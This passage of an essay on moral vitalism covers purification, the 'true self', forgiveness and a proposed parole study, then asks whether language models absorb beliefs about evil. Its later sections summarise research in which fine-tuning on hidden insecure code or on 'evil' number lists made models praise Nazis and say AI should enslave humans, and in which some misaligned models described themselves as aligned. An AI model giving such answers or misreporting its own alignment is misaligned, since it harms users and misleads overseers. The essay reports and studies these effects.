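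People also use purification when no one has done wrong. In Hindu India, contact with a lower caste has traditionally counted as polluting, and people have used the milk, urine and dung of cows as purifiers. Under Jewish dietary law, if forbidden food accidentally gets into permitted food and makes up less than a sixtieth of the volume, the food remains kosher. Nemeroff and Rozin think such rules allow people who worry a lot about contamination to get on with their lives. A rite of penance might do the same for a wrongdoer, by setting a point after which his neighbours must treat him as clean even if they still feel uneasy.

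The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described beliefs among the Azande of central Africa that fit neither the character account nor the idea of an invading force. The Azande he knew in the 1920s believed that witchcraft was a substance in the witch's belly, inherited from a parent. When an oracle named a man as the cause of someone's illness, he would blow water over a chicken's wing, say he had meant no harm, and ask his witchcraft to cool down. Nobody concluded from this inborn evil that he was beyond help, but he needed to keep the witchcraft inactive. So people can believe that evil is inside a person without thinking it will always make him do harm.

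### The self underneath

Belief in evil persons is hard to reconcile with research on the "true self", the part of someone that seems deepest and most authentic. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people see morality as essential to who a person is. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people also tend to see the true self as good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the experiments by Newman's team with 803 Americans.

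Participants read short descriptions of people who had changed, four for the better, four for the worse and four in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

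The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the true self for each moral change, calculated from Lee and Feldman's counts. Different participants saw the good and bad versions.

| Story | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79 | 50 |
| Business practices | 78 | 51 |
| Terrorism | 77 | 46 |
| Parent | 72 | 63 |
| Ethnic minorities | 66 | 56 |
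| Alcoholism | 65 | 35 |
| Romantic partner | 63 | 68 |
| Boss | 44 | 59 |

People tend to see the true self as good, but not always, since participants also traced more than half of the bad changes to it. Lee and Feldman name the romantic partner as the only exception, but in the story about the boss, participants were more likely to attribute the change to the true self if it was for the worse. Perhaps they thought that bosses and partners have something to gain by behaving well. The same suspicion would count against a prisoner who becomes religious just before his parole hearing.

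People also disagree about which changes are good. In the second experiment, conservatives rated changes such as an atheist becoming religious as more reflective of the person's true self than liberals did (6.63 against 4.89 on a nine-point scale). Liberals gave somewhat higher ratings than conservatives to changes such as a sexist coming to believe in equality (6.11 against 5.57). So a juror might think a criminal's reform reflects his true self only if she approves of how he has changed.

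The stories described ordinary people, so these results don't rule out a belief that most people are fundamentally good but a few are thoroughly evil. Nearly half of the participants thought that the person who turned to terrorism was following his true self. Belief in pure evil should predict who gave that answer, but neither experiment measured that belief.

Moral vitalism is easier to reconcile with a good true self, because a possessed person can be good underneath while something else causes the harm. Redeeming that person would mean restoring their true self. But the surface-self ratings don't support the idea that people attribute bad changes to outside influence. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each change reflected the surface self, and the averages for good and bad changes were almost identical (47.4 and 47.6). However, the surface self means what someone learned from society,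 so a participant who believed in evil forces might not have thought the question covered those forces.

*Addiction, Identity, Morality* uses the same theory, that people are good underneath, to predict that someone who becomes more moral should seem less changed than someone who becomes less moral, even if an illegal drug caused the improvement. Earlier studies had shown that whether a person started or stopped taking a drug mattered far less than whether the change was morally good or bad. The theory implies that a reformed murderer would seem like the same man, only closer to who he always was. That might make him easier to trust, but it would also make it harder for him to claim that he is no longer the person who killed.

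### Something to forgive

People who think that character is fixed tend not to forgive, according to *The Dark Side of Malleability*, while those who think it can change are more likely to explain bad behaviour by circumstances. The paper argues that people who believe character can change may also find it easier to do wrong themselves, because they expect to apologise or improve later. Moral vitalists don't clearly belong to either group, since they could think that a person's character is stable until an evil force enters it.

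Philosophers have found a different difficulty in forgiving a thoroughly evil person. If forgiveness depends on repentance, the offender decides when his victim may forgive him. *The Hardened Heart* (2005) explains that some accounts avoid this problem by appealing to a worth that everyone has, whatever they do. It objects that an offender who completely identifies with his evil acts gives no sign of this worth, so the victim has to take it on trust. Such an offender closely resembles the villain that believers in pure evil imagine, but the research on the true self suggests that many people would still assume there was some good in him.

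A possessed man, by contrast, may need no forgiveness if the force did the killing, as the older juror thinks. A moral vitalist who declines to say "I forgive him" might mean that the crime was unforgivable or that the man did nothing wrong. Ordinary questionnaires on forgiveness can't distinguish between these two meanings.

Religion could make moral vitalists more or less likely to think evildoers can be redeemed, since the same church may teach them about both Satan and mercy. *The Dynamics of Forgiveness* describes a Jewish teaching that God created repentance before the world, because humanity could not exist without it. *Forgiveness and Fundamentalism* reports a statewide American survey in which compassionate and fundamentalist beliefs were both related to people's views on how to treat offenders, and religion influenced support for rehabilitation as well as punishment.

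### A parole hearing

As of October 2026, no known study relates the Moral Vitalism Scale to forgiveness or to support for rehabilitation. A direct test would keep the crime the same and vary only the explanation for it. Adults would first complete the Moral Vitalism Scale and the scale for belief in pure evil, and answer questions about religious teachings on the devil and on mercy. Some weeks later, they would read that the man on the bus has served ten years and is applying for parole.

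In one version of the story, the criminal's sister says that he was always cruel underneath. In another she says that something evil got into him that morning, and in a third that he had lost his job and slept in his car for months. Because the explanation comes from the sister, participants who don't believe in evil forces can still make sense of the story. The researchers would also vary what happened in prison. Some participants would read only that he had caused no trouble, others that he had written to the victim's family and sent them his wages, and others that a priest had performed an exorcism and the man felt that something had left him.

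If people see evil as a fixed part of someone's character, none of these histories should do much to make the offender seem redeemable, and the letters may look like an act. If they see evil as a force, the exorcism should help most when the sister blames possession, and mainly among moral vitalists. On the harm account, remorse and repair should help whichever explanation the sister gives.

*What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* describes a view that rehabilitation means making an offender morally better, but a possessed man could become safe without becoming any better than he was before. The researchers should therefore ask participants separately whether he is likely to attack again, whether he has improved morally, and whether there was anything to forgive.

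Researchers should also ask participants how they would feel about sitting next to the offender. In a study by Nemeroff, people expected an enemy's flu to make them sicker than a lover's, but they rated themselves no more likely to catch it. Nemeroff and Rozin take this as a sign that emotional questions bring out magical thinking more than questions about probability do. Similarly, members of a parole board might accept that the offender is harmless and still not want him living next door to them.

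The experiment would need far more people than the early studies of moral vitalism had. Suppose moral vitalism correlates at .20 with support for parole when the sister blames possession, and at zero when she blames his character. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the number of people needed for each explanation is about

n = 3 + 2 × (2.8 / .203)² ≈ 384

where .203 is the correlation after a standard adjustment and 2.8 reflects the 80 per cent chance and the usual .05 threshold. Three explanations would take more than 1,100 people, and comparing the three prison histories within each would take more still.

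The analysis would also have to control for belief in pure evil. If moral vitalists were then more willing than others to release the man after the exorcism, but not after ten uneventful years, they would be treating evil as something that can leave a person. If they opposed parole in every version, they would seem to believe that evil stays in a person once it enters.

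## What systems trained on human judgements take over

A parole board could ask a chatbot whether the man on the bus is likely to attack again. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing. That writing includes sermons about Satan, exorcists' memoirs and news reports that call a murderer evil, so moral vitalism might influence the answer even if nobody who built the chatbot believes in evil forces.

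Training usually has two stages. First, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet, and the training program adjusts it to improve its predictions. But, as *Desired behaviors* explains, predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In the second stage, developers therefore collect people's ratings of the model's answers and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely.

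A model almost certainly learns sentences about evil forces from this training. A chatbot will write a sermon on the devil if asked, and an atheist's reply as well. A model could also learn the judgements that moral vitalists make, such as that a séance is dangerous, without ever mentioning a force. Or it could contain an internal representation that works like the belief, so that the same representation produces a warning about the séance, advice against wearing the murderer's sweater and some hope that the exorcism will work. That would be much harder to demonstrate, because a model can produce the right sentences and judgements without such a representation.

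### A hundred raters and a séance

Suppose developers ask 100 people whether Kristen's séance puts her at risk of possession, and 22 say yes, roughly the proportion of "yes" answers in the study by Bastian and colleagues. If the developers fit a model to the majority answer, it will answer "no" every time. If they fit it to all 100 answers, they will probably use a penalty for poor predictions such as

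penalty = −.22 × ln(p) − .78 × ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of answering "yes". The penalty is smallest when p is .22, so the model should say yes about a fifth of the time. A model that almost always said no, with p at .01, would have a penalty of 1.02 instead of .53.

Neither model has learned why anyone said yes. One rater may think a demon could enter Kristen, another may be remembering a film, and a third may have clicked the wrong button, but their answers all have the same effect on p. If the developers added the raters' written explanations to the training data, the model would learn to write similar explanations, but it would still only be learning to produce sentences about forces.

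The minority's view can also disappear when researchers test a model. If 22 per cent of raters say yes, a model that always says no would agree with a randomly chosen rater 78 per cent of the time, while a model that says yes 22 per cent of the time would agree only about 66 per cent of the time (.22² + .78²). A simple agreement score therefore favours the model that always gives the majority's answer. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) put each question to a model 50 times and scored only the most common answer. A model with a 22 per cent chance of saying yes would do so about 11 times in 50, and its score would be a "no".

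In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept more of the disagreement. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each of 62 moral stories and classed a story as ambiguous if opinion was close to evenly split, which was true of 29 of them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, matched the human classification for 41.9 per cent of the stories, and Delphi, an earlier system built for moral judgements, for 22.6 per cent. Those scores are out of date, but the method is still relevant to the séance, which it would class as a plain "no" even though 22 per cent said yes.

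The figure of 22 also depends on who the raters are. American students scored second highest of the 28 groups on the Moral Vitalism Scale and Finnish students scored lowest, so American raters might produce more warnings about séances than Finnish raters, although the ranking is unreliable. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models tuned on human feedback mostly reflected the opinions of liberal and well-educated people. Telling a model to play someone from another group didn't correct this.

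### Karma and the Loch Ness monster

As of October 2026, no known study has tested a language model with the Moral Vitalism Scale or with stories about moral contagion. The closest study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), concerns other supernatural beliefs. The researchers asked three models, all small by 2026 standards, whether 13 things exist, including witches, karma, werewolves and communication with the dead. They scored the answers from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist").

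The models averaged 1.20, slightly on the sceptical side of the midpoint. The average rose to 1.63 when Kim and colleagues removed some of the effects of safety training, and to 2.11 when they instead made the models more inclined to affirm their own consciousness. They conclude that safety training suppresses spiritual beliefs as a side effect.

A greater tendency to say yes could explain much of this. Answers to all 13 questions moved in the same direction, including the one about the Loch Ness monster. The models also became much more likely to attribute minds to natural things such as mountains and the wind. Their average on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 2.26, close to the 2.36 of a sample of Americans, to 6.99, which took them further from human beliefs. Their answers to 95 other survey questions did move closer to Americans' answers. But many of those questions were about religion,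 and a tendency to say yes would bring a model closer to Americans on a question such as whether there is life after death.

None of the 13 items mentions forces of good and evil. Karma comes closest, but people usually think of it as repaying good and bad deeds, not causing them. The study therefore shows that internal changes can alter the supernatural claims a model produces, but not whether any model produces the claims that define moral vitalism.

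There is better evidence that models learn which beliefs go together. Chuang and colleagues used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements, including one about evil spirits controlling a person's actions. They had ChatGPT play individual respondents and estimate their answers on a scale from −3 to 3. Given only facts such as a person's age, education and politics, it misjudged answers on one group of supernatural topics by an average of 2.58 points. Adding the person's answer on one topic from that group reduced the error to 1.26, while adding an answer on an unrelated topic reduced it only to 2.26. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, started with a smaller error and improved less, from 1.46 to 1.00.

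These averages don't show how well the models estimated answers about evil spirits, but they suggest that a model could learn much of the pattern of judgements that moral vitalism produces. If a user says she is afraid of séances, a model might correctly predict that she wouldn't wear a murderer's sweater. That wouldn't show that the model believes in good and evil forces, since a sociologist who doesn't believe in them could make the same prediction.

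A large body of research on models' moral judgements applies moral foundations theory, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of short scenes from 0 to 4. Some of the scenes show violations of purity, the foundation that Rudnev and colleagues consider closest to moral vitalism. But a model could rate an impure act as extremely wrong without treating the impurity as something that spreads to anyone who later touches the person who did it.

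The review describes the models' usual moral profile as rationalist, consequentialist and harm-avoidant. This profile seems closer to Gray's theory than to moral vitalism, though developers could also produce it by rewarding caution. It isn't very stable, because models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity that a prompt suggests. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this adaptation as a form of mimicry. It also cites evidence that researchers can identify moral categories from a model's internal activity. Identifying these categories is a first step towards finding a belief-like representation, but a model may represent "impure" only because it needs the category to understand a sentence about impurity.

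Models can depart from popular opinion. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that junior psychology students accepted 63 per cent of such myths and senior students 51 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o and 22 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), researchers gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and sorted the answers by a six-stage scheme of moral development. About 86 per cent of the answers used the language of the top two stages, which appeal to general principles, whereas people most often reason at the fourth, which stresses law and social order. A model might therefore tell everyone that séances are harmless, and appeal to general principles in doing so, even if many of its raters disagreed.

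Researchers can't easily work out a model's moral outlook from its behaviour, even when they assigned the outlook themselves. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had a model play characters in a simple simulated world. Each character had one of four motives, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Another program that saw only the characters' behaviour identified the motive at least 98 per cent of the time but the outlook only 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. It did best with chaotic evil characters (59 per cent), though one of them reported a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities. The game also treats evil as part of a character's nature, so even perfect identification would have shown only that the program could recognise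 evil people.

### Insecure code

Experiments with bad training data provide striking evidence that models learn something general about evil. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as they expected. It also gave sinister answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans and praising Nazi ideology.

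The extra training raised the share of misaligned answers to a selected set of questions from zero to 20 per cent. Misaligned here roughly means harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters, because someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program looks malicious and a teacher who writes one as an example does not. In Gray's theory, people judge wrongdoing in a similar way.

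In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued lists of numbers. They then removed that instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave some misaligned answers, most often when a question's format resembled the training data. Training on lists from an ordinary GPT-4o had almost no such effect.

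*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which the researchers removed 666, the number of the beast, and other numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining numbers could still cause misalignment. The effect therefore does not require recognisable symbols of evil, such as 666, which a moral vitalist might suspect of having carried something evil into the model.

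### A villain or just bad answers?

Betley and colleagues do not settle what causes emergent misalignment, but other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers appear with a particular kind of content or speaker. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern and see how the model's answers change.

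*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a "toxic persona" pattern that makes a model more misaligned when strengthened and less misaligned when weakened. The paper also reports that a little extra training on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Strengthening a single pattern inside a normal model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

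One reading of these results is that models have a general notion of an evil character, learned from the villains in human writing. Training on harmful answers would strengthen this notion because a villain is the sort of character who would give such answers. The stories that Vetter and colleagues found make this reading plausible. If so, models have taken over something like the villain of the myth of pure evil.

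Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a pattern in a model before any bad training. Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once as the words of a dangerously reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded the difference in its internal numbers. Blocking this pattern throughout the bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern made no difference. When Nadaf added the pattern to the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

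A model can hardly write dialogue for a reckless doctor without some representation of recklessness, just as a novelist has to understand a poisoner to write one. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the model had been bad all along, though someone who believes in evil essences might conclude that it does. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the treatment did more than remove a bad character. The study covered only one model, and in Nadaf's own training runs the intent behind the code didn't matter in the way Betley and colleagues found. Flawed code with an educational purpose led to slightly more misaligned answers than the same code without one (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2).

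Nadaf's pattern separates reckless speakers from careful ones, and recklessness is not evil. Other explanations also don't require an evil character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same internal pattern in models trained on different kinds of bad data. They argue that training produces general badness more easily than badness confined to one subject. The shared pattern might then mean little more than "give the worse answer". *Value Entanglement* (2026) makes this more believable by reporting that some models conflate different kinds of good. Its tests include ratings of how moral an action is and how grammatical a sentence is, and a model that mixed these up could have a general pattern for badness that looked like a pattern for evil.

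The misaligned models don't always behave like one consistent character either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful material, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned AI systems. This doesn't rule out an evil character, since such a character might lie about itself, but researchers can't assume that every case involves the same one.

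*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. The model's answers as any one character become less consistent. On this account, some of the sinister answers occur because the model is becoming less able to keep to a role, not because it has adopted the role of a villain.

None of these explanations requires a belief in evil forces. A pattern for "villain" represents a kind of person, and a pattern for "worse answer" represents only the quality of an answer. The experiments measured how harmful the models' answers were, not how the models explained evil. If asked, a model that praises Nazis might attribute their crimes to an evil force, wicked leaders or unemployment.

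Researchers could look for a representation of evil as a force by using a story with no villain, such as the one about the family moving into the massacre house. A pattern for evil characters should have little influence on a model's advice to the family. If a different pattern did influence the advice, researchers could change that pattern and check the model's other answers. If its answers about the séance and the murderer's sweater changed but its answers about the Loch Ness monster did not, the model would have something that worked like a belief in evil as a force.
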